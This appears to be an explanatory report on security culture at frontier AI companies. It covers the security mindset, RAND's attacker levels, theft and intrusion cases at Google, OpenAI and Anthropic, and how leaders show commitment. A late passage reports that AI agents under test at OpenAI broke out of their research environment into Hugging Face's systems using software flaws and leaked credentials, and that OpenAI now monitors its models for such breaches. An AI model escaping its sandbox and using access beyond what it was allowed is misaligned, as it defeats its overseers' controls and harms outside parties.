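# Building a security mindset in AI companies: management commitment, staff training and remote-work policy

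## What a security mindset is and what it protects in an AI company

A security mindset is the habit of asking how an adversary could abuse a system or routine. The term comes from computer security, but the habit applies equally to a visitor badge, a travel booking or a conversation at a conference dinner. It matters to frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, because criminals, rivals and foreign states want those models and the knowledge of how to build better ones. Encryption and access controls provide part of the protection, but much of the remaining risk depends on what employees and their managers say, which devices they use, where they work and how they respond to a warning.

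### Thinking about how things fail

Explanations of the security mindset usually start with an anecdote from *The Security Mindset* by the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008). He and a friend opened an ant farm, a children's kit for keeping live ants, and found a card for the buyer to fill in with an address so that the company could post the ants. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by mail, while Schneier noticed that the company would send them to anyone whose address was on the card. Schneier writes that engineers learn to think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail, and that designers who never learn to think this second way miss most security problems.

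Several readers commenting on the essay objected that good engineers plan for failure all the time. One of them, Pat Cahalan, gave an answer that seems right. He said that engineers mostly study failures with no intelligence behind them, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security people study failures that somebody causes on purpose. Planning for lost laptops does not prepare a company for a thief who follows a particular researcher to the airport.

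A program that almost never fails by accident can still be easy to attack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives an example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows roughly 10^2,400 different inputs, and misbehaves on 10^100 of them. At a billion random inputs a second, nobody would see it misbehave before the end of the universe. An attacker who understands the program can choose inputs deliberately and may find a bad one quickly.

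### Ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill

Yudkowsky's main contribution is to split the mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls "ordinary paranoia", is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is looking for the assumptions a defence depends on and removing them where possible.

His example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an attacker might read the file, so he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. But the computer can still decrypt the file, and an attacker who can read one hidden place on the disk can probably read the other. The deeper solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled value that the computer can check a login attempt against but cannot turn back into the password. The system's safety then no longer depends on keeping the file secret.

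*The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a reply to Schneier on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) that Yudkowsky quotes, describes an everyday case. Companies were sending email from a made-up "do not reply" address at a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began to receive the bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. Any sender could have prevented this by no longer using an address they did not control, without having to be clever enough to work out which replies might be dangerous.

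MIRI's dialogue offers an exercise for practising the deeper skill. People write down why they think a system is safe, then replace every hopeful phrase with a plain factual claim that might be false. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" (about 10^15 equally likely possibilities) and "no attacker gets more than a trillion tries". The limit on tries depends on three further claims, that the system forces a one-second gap between attempts, that the attack lasts less than a month, and that the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. Together, these limits allow about 780 billion tries, so the trillion-try limit holds if all three claims are true.

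The same exercise works on staff routines. "Our people will recognise a fake login page" is a hopeful phrase. Training staff to spot fakes is useful, but it is ordinary paranoia because it still relies on them always succeeding. Phishing-resistant authentication removes that assumption, because staff log in with a hardware key or passkey that will not work on a fake site.

The boundary between the two halves is Yudkowsky's own. The philanthropist in the dialogue objects that the difference looks like one of degree, and the professional concedes that real categories are often fuzzy. Whether the difference is one of degree or of kind, a company programme that only warns about known tricks will lag behind people who invent new ones.

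It is less certain that the mindset can be taught than most training plans assume. Schneier thinks it is far easier to teach cryptography or safecracking than this way of looking at the world. He is nonetheless interested in a University of Washington course in which Tadayoshi Kohno had students write security reviews of ordinary things. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and asked who else could do the same. *Security is Mathematics*, another reply to Schneier, disagrees with him, arguing that universities have trained people to question hidden assumptions for centuries. Yudkowsky thinks that classes can build ordinary paranoia, but when the philanthropist asks whether his exercise trains the deeper skill, the professional only guesses that it might. All of them argue from experience, and none reports a measured result.

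### Mindset, culture and compliance

A security mindset is often confused with security culture and compliance. Security culture is the shared assumptions and habits that determine how staff treat security when nobody is checking. Compliance means meeting stated requirements, and an outsider judges it from records of completed courses, signed agreements and configured devices.

**Example – a request for slides**

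A researcher receives a message from a conference organiser asking for her slides a week early. She shows a security mindset when she wonders whether the organiser really sent it and who would benefit from seeing unpublished results. When she mentions it to colleagues, they may help her check or tease her for being paranoid, and their reaction is part of the company's security culture. Compliance is what the company's training system records, in her case that she finished the annual security course in March. That record would be the same if she had sent the slides without a thought.

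A security mindset, a security culture and good records can each exist without the others. A team of suspicious people may have a poor culture if they keep their suspicions to themselves, and a company with perfect records may have neither the mindset nor the culture. Records are the easiest of the three for an auditor to see, which is a reason to read them cautiously.

### Two assets: weights and insights

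Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. They are stored in large files, and anyone who copies those files can run or adapt the model without further research. A company can keep the files in a few well-guarded places. A 2024 report on protecting weights from the research organisation RAND set a benchmark under which weights stay on servers and never on laptops, which prevents entire categories of attack.

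Algorithmic insights are harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work to this second asset, which it defines as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight may concern how to train a model, improve it after training or run it more cheaply. The same insight may exist at once in code, a design document, a slide and the memories of a dozen people.

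The two assets also differ in what a thief gains. Stolen weights give immediate use of one model, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. To benefit from an insight, the thief needs the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, or a buyer who has them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. An adversary who had learned of it before publication would have gained no working model, but would have had an advantage in training each later one. Such advantages can be considerable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

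Some of the most valuable insights are small enough to leak easily. Participants in the RAND study said the core idea of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A glimpse of a few lines of code on a screen may be enough. RAND cites a 2016 experiment in which testers, with permission, tried to capture sensitive information by sight at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and just under half of all attempts succeeded in less than 15 minutes. The experiment covered offices in general, and a glimpsed password is easier to use than a glimpsed training method, so the figure is better evidence of how exposed screens are than of how often AI research leaks.

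Technical controls alone cannot contain this kind of leak. Software can block a download, but it cannot stop a researcher from explaining a training trick to a friendly stranger who has deliberately steered the conversation there, a technique that intelligence officers call elicitation. AI research also rewards open discussion, and the researcher may not realise that a given detail is secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights, six of which are not on the list for weights. One of the six, poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets, is technical. The other five are former employees, elicitation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance devices inside it, and looking over someone's shoulder.

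### RAND's five attackers and five levels

Calling a company secure means little without saying which attackers it is secure against. RAND therefore sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and matches each class with a security level (SL1 to SL5). The definitions come from the 2024 report, and the 2026 study reuses them.

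| Attacker class | Scale of one operation | Who this covers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; more experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1: can likely stop these attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, with their own attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | SL2: can likely stop most of these efforts |
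| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely stop these attackers |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | About 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely stop most of these operations |
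| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | About 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | SL5: could plausibly claim to stop most of these operations |

The wording is more cautious at the higher levels, and even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection. The levels are cumulative, and a company can choose different ones for its insights and its weights, which RAND labels ISL and WSL. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for WSL4 but stays at ISL2 because it thinks thieves are more likely to target its weights.

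The framework describes what a company would probably need to protect a given insight from a given class of attacker. It does not prescribe a level, settle which insights deserve protection, or rank the measures within a level, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using the benchmarks as a compliance checklist. They expect the burden to rise steeply from level to level. The first two levels add little to normal work, while the top two affect employees' travel, remote work and personal relationships.

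### What the experts thought weak attackers could do

The 2026 study's most important result for anyone who runs a staff programme is that the experts judged several routes feasible for every class of attacker, including the weakest, OC1. These routes included social engineering (deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or information), exposed credentials, wrongly configured systems, former employees and compromised software components. According to RAND, they succeed mainly through human and process failures by the defender, so the attacker needs little skill. A company that prepares only for foreign intelligence services may still lose an insight to someone who spends a few days on an attack and finds a password that an engineer left in a public code repository.

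The evidence for this is expert judgement from a small group. In May 2025, RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco with twenty specialists, ten attending in person and ten contributing in writing. The researchers also conducted eight 45-minute interviews, which RAND describes as follow-ups, so they may have added few new people. Participants judged whether each kind of attack was feasible for each class of attacker, and the researchers aggregated these yes-or-no answers and converted them to a five-point scale. They combined the ratings with a targeted literature search, then took comments on a draft from participants and from attendees of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

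Such ratings show what experienced people believe an attacker could do, but not how often it happens or how much a given measure would reduce it. The make-up of the group also matters. Security engineers and security leaders were the largest groups, with four each, and three participants specialised in human intelligence, the recruiting and manipulating of people, which the workshop then named as its highest-priority threat. Only one participant was an AI researcher, so the people whose work the stricter rules would disrupt were barely represented, and the loss of productivity was among the points on which the experts disagreed most. The study is a reasonable guide to the first two levels and the importance of insiders, on which the experts agreed much more closely.

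If the most common weaknesses are human and procedural, the remedy has to start with the people who decide what gets time and money. In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's follow-up dialogue, the philanthropist proposes that a risky new project hire an adviser with the right mindset. The professional objects that an adviser without authority has to win an argument over every precaution. She would want three experienced people with real power, one of them a cofounder. This is an argument, not a finding, but RAND's second level also relies on management. Managers keep sensitive research within the teams that need it, and no technical barrier enforces that rule.

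Leaders set priorities, and rules and training then shape how employees respond to an odd email or a curious stranger. Leaders cannot see most of that behaviour directly, so they learn about it from the problems staff report and from measurements of what staff do. They need both sources to correct the rules, the training and their own priorities.

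## Learning from thefts, spying and break-ins at AI companies

RAND's experts judged what attackers could do to an AI company. Five cases from 2022 to 2026 show what some people did, or what prosecutors and hackers say they did. An engineer at Google copied trade secrets, and prosecutors accuse an engineer at OpenAI of bugging a meeting room. Outsiders got into internal systems twice at OpenAI and once at Anthropic.

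The evidence is uneven. Only the Google case has gone to trial, and the judge later overturned half of the jury's verdict. The OpenAI engineer has not yet stood trial. Accounts of the three break-ins come from the companies, the hackers and unnamed people who spoke to reporters.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains large AI models. The Justice Department's January 2026 press release, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, summarises the trial evidence. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages containing trade secrets from Google's network to his personal cloud account. The pages described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

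By June 2022, while he was copying the files, Ding was discussing the post of chief technology officer at a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested*, its March 2024 release on the original indictment, alleges that he spent almost five months in China from October 2022, and that in December 2023, when he was there again, another Google employee scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance so that he would seem to be at work. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer.

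One weakness was broad access. Ding's lawyers told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, and that the company labelled confidential material inconsistently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In their opening statement, they had pointed to a cartoon marked "Confidential", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The lawyers had a reason to stress these points, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The jury convicted Ding anyway, which means that Google's measures met the legal standard, but measures can meet that standard without being strong enough to stop a thief. Tighter access could have reduced what Ding took, though it would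 not have stopped him altogether, since his job involved the same chips and networks.

Google was also slow to notice. No one questioned Ding until more than eighteen months after his first upload. According to the indictment, he got past the software that Google uses to spot confidential data leaving its network by changing the form of the material before he uploaded it.

Managers can learn the most from that first conversation, which The Wire China describes from the investigator's testimony at the trial. In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files to a personal account. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and take colleagues with him. The investigator called him by video at 9 a.m. California time. Ding was in China, where it was 1 a.m., and the investigator noticed that the room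 was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one. Ding, who had by then uploaded more than 14,000 pages, signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

Three weeks later, Google received a tip about a talk Ding had given to investors in Beijing. This time the investigators checked his work laptop's activity logs and found hundreds of uploads, many with file names that matched internal codenames for Google's most advanced AI chips. They passed the information to the FBI within days.

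Those uploads happened well before the video call. Google probably could have found them in early December if the investigator had searched the logs more widely before accepting Ding's word. He suspected possible poaching of staff and limited his questions to that. Comparing the badge records with the location of Ding's laptop might also have shown that something was wrong. In the end, a tip exposed Ding after he had advertised his Google experience on stage. If he had been more discreet, he might have left with the files.

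In January 2026 the jury found Ding guilty on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), so older accounts that call him a convicted spy are out of date. The theft convictions stand, and on 1 September the judge sentenced him to just under a year in prison. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had passed the secrets to anybody.

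The judge's August ruling called Ding's theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At the sentencing he spoke of a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The two descriptions seem to conflict, but both can be true of a man who kept copying for a year without much of a plan. Ding belongs with the insiders in RAND's third class of attacker, OC3.

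### A recording device in an OpenAI conference room

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025, concerns conversations rather than files. On 30 September 2026, the company's security team found a small audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, where leaders discussed research, product plans and dealings with governments. OpenAI concluded that somebody had installed it about two days earlier.

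Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, sets out the allegations in the criminal complaint. Cameras recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery. On 5 October he went into the room and appeared to look behind the television. Security staff found his unattended bag elsewhere in the building that same day, with a second, similar recorder inside. Prosecutors also accuse him of asking an AI chatbot for help building such a device. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

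If the allegations are true, excessive access to both rooms and information helped him. The complaint says Alfozan had no authority to enter the room or take part in meetings there, so OpenAI had a rule but no barrier that reliably enforced it. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to ask about buildings, meeting rooms, calendars and where leaders worked. A Reuters report published by NDTV adds that he used a staff AI tool to find documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about who was likely to meet Saudi ministers. An engineer who wanted such details would once have had to ask an assistant or a colleague, who might have wondered why. A search tool that answers every employee removes that check unless the company limits what each person can find or reviews unusual questions.

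Whether anyone recruited Alfozan is disputed. According to the court filing, he was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to hire him for a new AI venture. His lawyer denies any foreign plot (Los Angeles Times, *Here's what we know about the man*, 2026). Job offers from abroad are common in this industry and do not by themselves make someone a spy. Alfozan's background would have reassured most employers. He had studied at MIT and had worked at Meta (Combs, *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect 'came to the US with a dream'*, 2026).

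OpenAI's security team found the device and stopped the recording, and the company says it used its own AI product to identify who had planted it. Two days is much quicker than the eighteen months at Google, but the figure is OpenAI's own estimate and covers only this recorder. A door that opened only for authorised people might have prevented the installation.

Prosecutors have charged Alfozan with illegally intercepting spoken communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison, but not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He is presumed innocent. OpenAI dismissed him and says it has no indications that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data. That statement does not address what people said in the room while the recorder was there.

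### Break-ins from outside

Outsiders can steal information without recruiting an employee if they can get into the places where employees write things down. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's Slack, the messaging service its staff use for everyday work. The New York Times made the break-in public in July 2024, more than a year later.

Reuters, in the report on NDTV, writes that the intruder took details about GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. OpenAI says that the intruder reached only channels available to the whole company. Both statements can be true if staff discussed GPT-4's workings in a company-wide channel, the least protected part of Slack. In that case, keeping such details in smaller channels would have limited the loss even if the intruder had still got in.

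OpenAI acknowledges the break-in, but it is uncertain how much technical detail the hacker took. These accounts also don't explain how the hacker got in or how long the company took to notice, so the case offers no lesson about passwords, phishing or monitoring.

Three years later, OpenAI had a similar problem with its code. The cybersecurity firm Hacktron AI says three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026. From there they reached some internal systems, including the single large repository where OpenAI keeps most of its code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone with access to the code could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some employees had long worried about this. OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict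 controls, and that the shared one contains no model weights or critical details of its models.

The shared repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders. AI agents can now search that much material, which removes whatever protection the disorder gave. The Hacktron researchers used an AI model made by Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. A company can rely on a hidden assumption like this without anyone having decided that confusing code was a defence.

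Hacktron told OpenAI what it had found, and OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely. That response broadly supports Hacktron's claims but does not confirm every detail. Better protection of the accounts might have kept the researchers out, but there is no public explanation of how they got in, so it is unclear whether staff made a mistake. Whether or not they did, limiting what each account could access would have helped.

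Anthropic had its own incident in late October 2026. Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity startup, said it had hacked into Anthropic's systems and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the data accessed included some business contact information for customers and partners, and a set of basic user account records. Cathedral's chief executive did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

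The two accounts overlap only in part. Anthropic confirms that somebody accessed data, but its statement, as reported by Reuters, mentions neither Slack nor models, and the word "included" means that other data may have been accessed too. Cathedral's claim about model details is therefore an allegation. If it is right, the weakness was the same one that the 2023 hacker found at OpenAI, and the same remedy would have reduced the damage. Both companies have tried to keep some of the openness of academic research, partly because it attracts staff and helps people have ideas, so moving technical discussion into smaller groups has a real drawback.

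### The weaknesses side by side

The table sorts the cases by four weaknesses. "Unknown" means that the public accounts do not settle the point.

| Case | Too much access | Slow detection | Deceived or recruited employee | Departing employee | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google, 2022–23 | Yes, according to his lawyers: over 160,000 people could open many of the files | Yes: more than 18 months to the first questions | Yes: a Chinese company courted him, and a colleague allegedly scanned his badge | Yes: he downloaded the files shortly before resigning | Theft proven, appeal pending; espionage counts overturned |
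| Slack intrusion, OpenAI, 2023 | Yes: company-wide channels | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of one | Acknowledged by OpenAI; extent of the loss unclear |
| Hacktron, OpenAI, July 2026 | Yes: staff accounts led to shared code | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of one | Claimed by Hacktron; OpenAI thanked it for the findings |
| Alfozan, OpenAI, September 2026 | Alleged: a restricted room and executives' plans | No: about two days, by OpenAI's estimate | Disputed: alleged contact with a would-be employer | No sign of one | Charged, not tried |
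| Cathedral, Anthropic, October 2026 | Alleged: Slack channels with model details | Unknown | Unknown | No sign of one | Claimed by Cathedral; Anthropic confirms that someone accessed some data |

Too much access is the only weakness that appears in every row, at least as an allegation. This is partly hindsight, because every theft requires access to something, and almost any access looks excessive after a theft. But several cases involve access that people plainly did not need for their work, such as an engineer's access to executives' travel plans or an employee's access to unrelated projects.

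In Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, recommends that AI developers start by listing their proprietary data and who can access it. This costs little and would apply to all five cases, but it would not catch everyone. Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Axios that stopping every insider is close to impossible without filming employees at all times or checking them whenever they leave the building.

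The column on departing employees contains one clear case, which shows the limits of an exit interview. Ding did most of his copying long before he resigned. A company that checked only his last few weeks would have seen the final download to his computer but missed the year of uploads those files came from. The check has to cover earlier activity too, and it should begin when there is a reason for concern, even if the employee says they are staying.

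Five cases cannot show how often such incidents happen. They exclude thefts that nobody detected, and Ding's nearly went undetected. They also exclude attempts that good habits prevented, because there is rarely a court record when a researcher declines to answer a stranger's question or a colleague refuses to lend a badge. Two of the five come from security firms that announced their own successes, and such firms have little reason to publicise their failed attempts to enter a company. None of the cases involves a fraudulent remote hire, although that is a known way into technology companies.

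For the same reasons, the table is a poor guide to which company is safer. OpenAI appears three times, which may reflect weaker security, more attackers, more press attention or more willingness to find and disclose problems. If a company never checked behind its televisions, an offence like the one Alfozan is accused of would go undetected and would not appear in the table. A company's internal records of near misses can fill part of this gap if staff report them.

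## Showing management commitment

Most of the remedies for the weaknesses in these cases require a senior person to act. A security team can recommend that fewer people have access to a code repository, but it usually cannot postpone a launch, borrow fifty engineers or make a research group accept the change. Managers who can do these things show their commitment by what they decide, fund, delay and do themselves. Their decisions leave records, so outsiders can look for evidence of that commitment.

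### Six decisions for leaders

Leaders should first make one executive responsible for the whole company's security. That person needs control over the engineers who will do the work. A chief information security officer (CISO), who heads the security department, often lacks that control. OpenAI has had a CISO, Dane Stuckey, since October 2024. According to the Reuters report on NDTV, Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, has recently taken charge of securing the company's internal systems. A product chief can reassign engineers quickly but also has products to ship, and may be tempted to declare the security work finished early. Someone who isn't responsible for shipping products should therefore check it.

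The CISO can provide that check with the power to stop work and regular meetings with the board without the chief executive in the room. A right to advise is not enough, because leaders can overrule advisers. For example, under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for managing severe risks from its models, an internal group recommends safeguards, leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

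OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a stronger arrangement, which the company adopted in August 2026 to monitor its own AI models. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, without having to persuade a vice-president first. A company could apply the same rule to staff accounts, for instance when one starts copying an unusual amount of research.

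Leaders then have to budget money and staff for more than the security department. Engineers in other departments spend time on repairs, and some protections use computing power that researchers want. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing it monitors. Unless leaders budget for this in advance, the security team has to bargain for it with the researchers whose experiments would slow down.

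Managers should also state in advance which deadlines they will postpone for security problems, because a launch date is hardest to move in the week before the launch. A useful rule specifies which problem delays which date, since "security comes first" is too vague to settle an argument.

**Example – a launch and an open finding**

Suppose a company plans to release a model on Thursday, and on Monday a tester discovers that 200 contractor accounts can still read the storage holding the company's model weights. The product lead wants to release on time and fix the accounts the following week, since nobody seems to have misused them. But in January the executives signed a rule that blocks any release while anyone outside a named list can read the weights. The CISO applies the rule, engineers stop working on the launch to fix the accounts, and the model comes out four days late. Without the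 rule, the CISO would have had to persuade the product lead that fixing the accounts justified delaying the release.

Leaders can also withdraw such a rule. Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* that in February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to stop developing its models if they outpaced its safety procedures. The rule should therefore state who can change it and how much notice they must give.

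Performance reviews and pay show staff what the company rewards, so both should take security into account. If a manager's bonus falls with every incident her team reports, the team may report fewer incidents even though just as many occur. Rewarding things that people control, such as fixing known weaknesses on time, is safer. Senior leaders should have the most pay at stake because they decide between security and speed.

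Finally, leaders have to follow the same rules as everyone else. They are attractive targets, as the recorder in OpenAI's executive conference room suggests, and junior staff find it hard to refuse them an exception. *Cyber security culture principles* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets out six principles, one of which is that leaders are responsible for their effect on security culture. The other five are to treat security as a way to help the organisation reach its goals, to build enough trust for people to be open about problems, to embrace change, to encourage social norms that favour secure behaviour, and to keep rules accessible and easy to understand.

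These principles are advice, but they offer a practical way to judge requests for special treatment. If a director wants an exemption from the login procedure because it is too slow, his staff probably find it slow too, and he should have it improved for everyone.

The table gives a record that would prove each decision, and a weaker one that a company might offer instead.

| Decision | Record that would prove it | Record that proves little |
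|---|---|---|
| One accountable executive | A signed appointment, and the risks that person has since accepted in writing | An organisation chart |
| Line to the board and power to stop work | Minutes of private meetings with directors; a log of who ordered and who lifted each stoppage | A policy that gives the CISO "authority" |
| Budget and staffing | Money spent, posts filled and computing power allocated, compared with what the security team requested | An announced total |
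| Deadlines that yield | The dated rule, and launch records that show delays and the reasons for them | A statement that security comes first |
| Reviews and pay | The bonus formula, and the amounts the company paid or withheld under it | A line about security on the review form |
| Same rules for leaders | A list of current exceptions by seniority; device records for executives | A video in which the chief executive introduces the training |

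An empty log of stoppages may mean that nothing needed stopping or that nobody dared to stop anything. To judge which, an auditor can compare the log with the alarms and warnings from the same period.

### Microsoft after the 2023 intrusion

Microsoft is the best-documented case of a company trying most of these steps. In the summer of 2023, a hacking group based in China broke into Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department and got into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's account, according to CFO Dive.

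The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a government panel that investigated major incidents, published its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* in April 2024. The review blames a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft, calls the intrusion preventable and concludes that the company's security culture was inadequate. According to GeekWire, the Board wanted the chief executive and the directors to oversee security reforms closely and hold all senior leaders accountable for them. Dark Reading's *Feds to Microsoft* reports that the Board also asked for a public plan with specific timelines and wanted security reforms to take priority over new features.

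Microsoft had announced its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) before the report and enlarged it afterwards. It accepted all 16 recommendations that applied to it and added 18 objectives of its own. In May 2024 it told staff in *Prioritizing security above all else* that part of the senior leadership team's pay would depend on progress against security plans and milestones. SecurityWeek reported that Charlie Bell, Microsoft's security chief, promised to prioritise security over all other features and to place a deputy CISO in each product team.

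By September 2024 Microsoft had also created a security governance council and announced that every employee's performance review would cover security, according to Computer Weekly. Senior leaders were to review progress every week. By April 2025 they were reviewing it biweekly and the board quarterly, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). If "biweekly" means every two weeks, the leaders had halved the frequency of their reviews within about seven months. That may suit a long programme, but a board should ask about such a change.

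Microsoft's April 2025 progress report, *Securing our future*, puts the company's security effort at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months. The November 2025 report of the same title puts it at 35,000 engineers. An "equivalent" can combine many people's part-time work, so outsiders cannot tell how much product work the company gave up.

Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a sceptical commentary, rejects Microsoft's claim that its Secure Future Initiative (SFI) is the largest security effort in history. It argues that Microsoft kept developing its core software, whereas 22 years earlier it had halted that development for another security programme, Trustworthy Computing. The objection has some force, because customers can see when a product is delayed but cannot verify how many engineers are working on security. Still, a company can improve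 its security a great deal without stopping all other work.

### What Microsoft's figures measure

Microsoft's *Securing our future* (July 2026) gives the latest figures, which include counts of work done and measures of the state of controls, such as how many accounts have a strong login. An outcome would be a change in what attackers achieve, such as how often they get in or how long they stay unnoticed.

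| Figure for July 2026 | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| More than 99% of full-time employees completed mandatory training | Activity | Whether they behave differently |
| More than 550,000 serious open-source vulnerabilities fixed | Activity | How many remain |
| Phishing-resistant authentication protects 99.97% of user/device pairs | State of a control | What the other pairs can reach |
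| More than 732,000 resources closed to public access | State of a control | How many others should be closed |
| 83% of software pipelines blocked from unapproved package sources | State of a control | When the other 17% will follow |

The login figure is much better evidence than the training figure, because phishing-resistant authentication protects an account whether or not its owner remembers the course. The remaining 0.03 percent still matters because an attacker may need only one user/device pair, and in a company with a million pairs, 0.03 percent would be 300.

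None of these figures measures outcomes, such as whether the group that broke into Microsoft in 2023 would fail today, or how quickly Microsoft would notice it. Realistic attack tests, repeated over several years with the time to detection recorded, would come closer to measuring these outcomes.

The programme is also unfinished by its own standards. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* says the November 2025 report had 28 objectives. If the total has not changed, ten objectives are in none of these groups.

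The Board's main criticism was of Microsoft's culture. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) records a nine-point rise in surveyed engineers' sentiment about security since February 2024. That is encouraging, but engineers whose performance reviews now cover security may have a reason to answer favourably.

Microsoft's experience shows that a very large company can extend a strong control to almost all of its accounts, which probably requires leaders to refuse most requests for exceptions. The pay rule, the reviews, the deputy CISOs and the extra engineers all came within about a year, under heavy public pressure, so it is unclear which mattered most. Outsiders could better judge the pay rule if they knew how much pay executives lost for missed milestones.

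### OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its research environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They combined several weaknesses, including unknown software flaws and leaked credentials, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*.

OpenAI's response interrupted its core business. It first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also put its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.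 OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research". Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that researchers could not proceed with their workloads until these met the new requirements, however long that took. OpenAI clearly put security ahead of deadlines here, although it made the rule after the incident.

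It is less clear how many engineers OpenAI moved. One unnamed person told Reuters that Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August. The Tribune's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* refers to 25 percent of "product engineers", while Hale (2026), in *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*, describes a request that a quarter of developers set aside some time. The investment would be large if a quarter of the engineers worked on nothing else for a month, but small if each gave only an occasional afternoon. Project records would settle how many engineers took part and how much time they gave.

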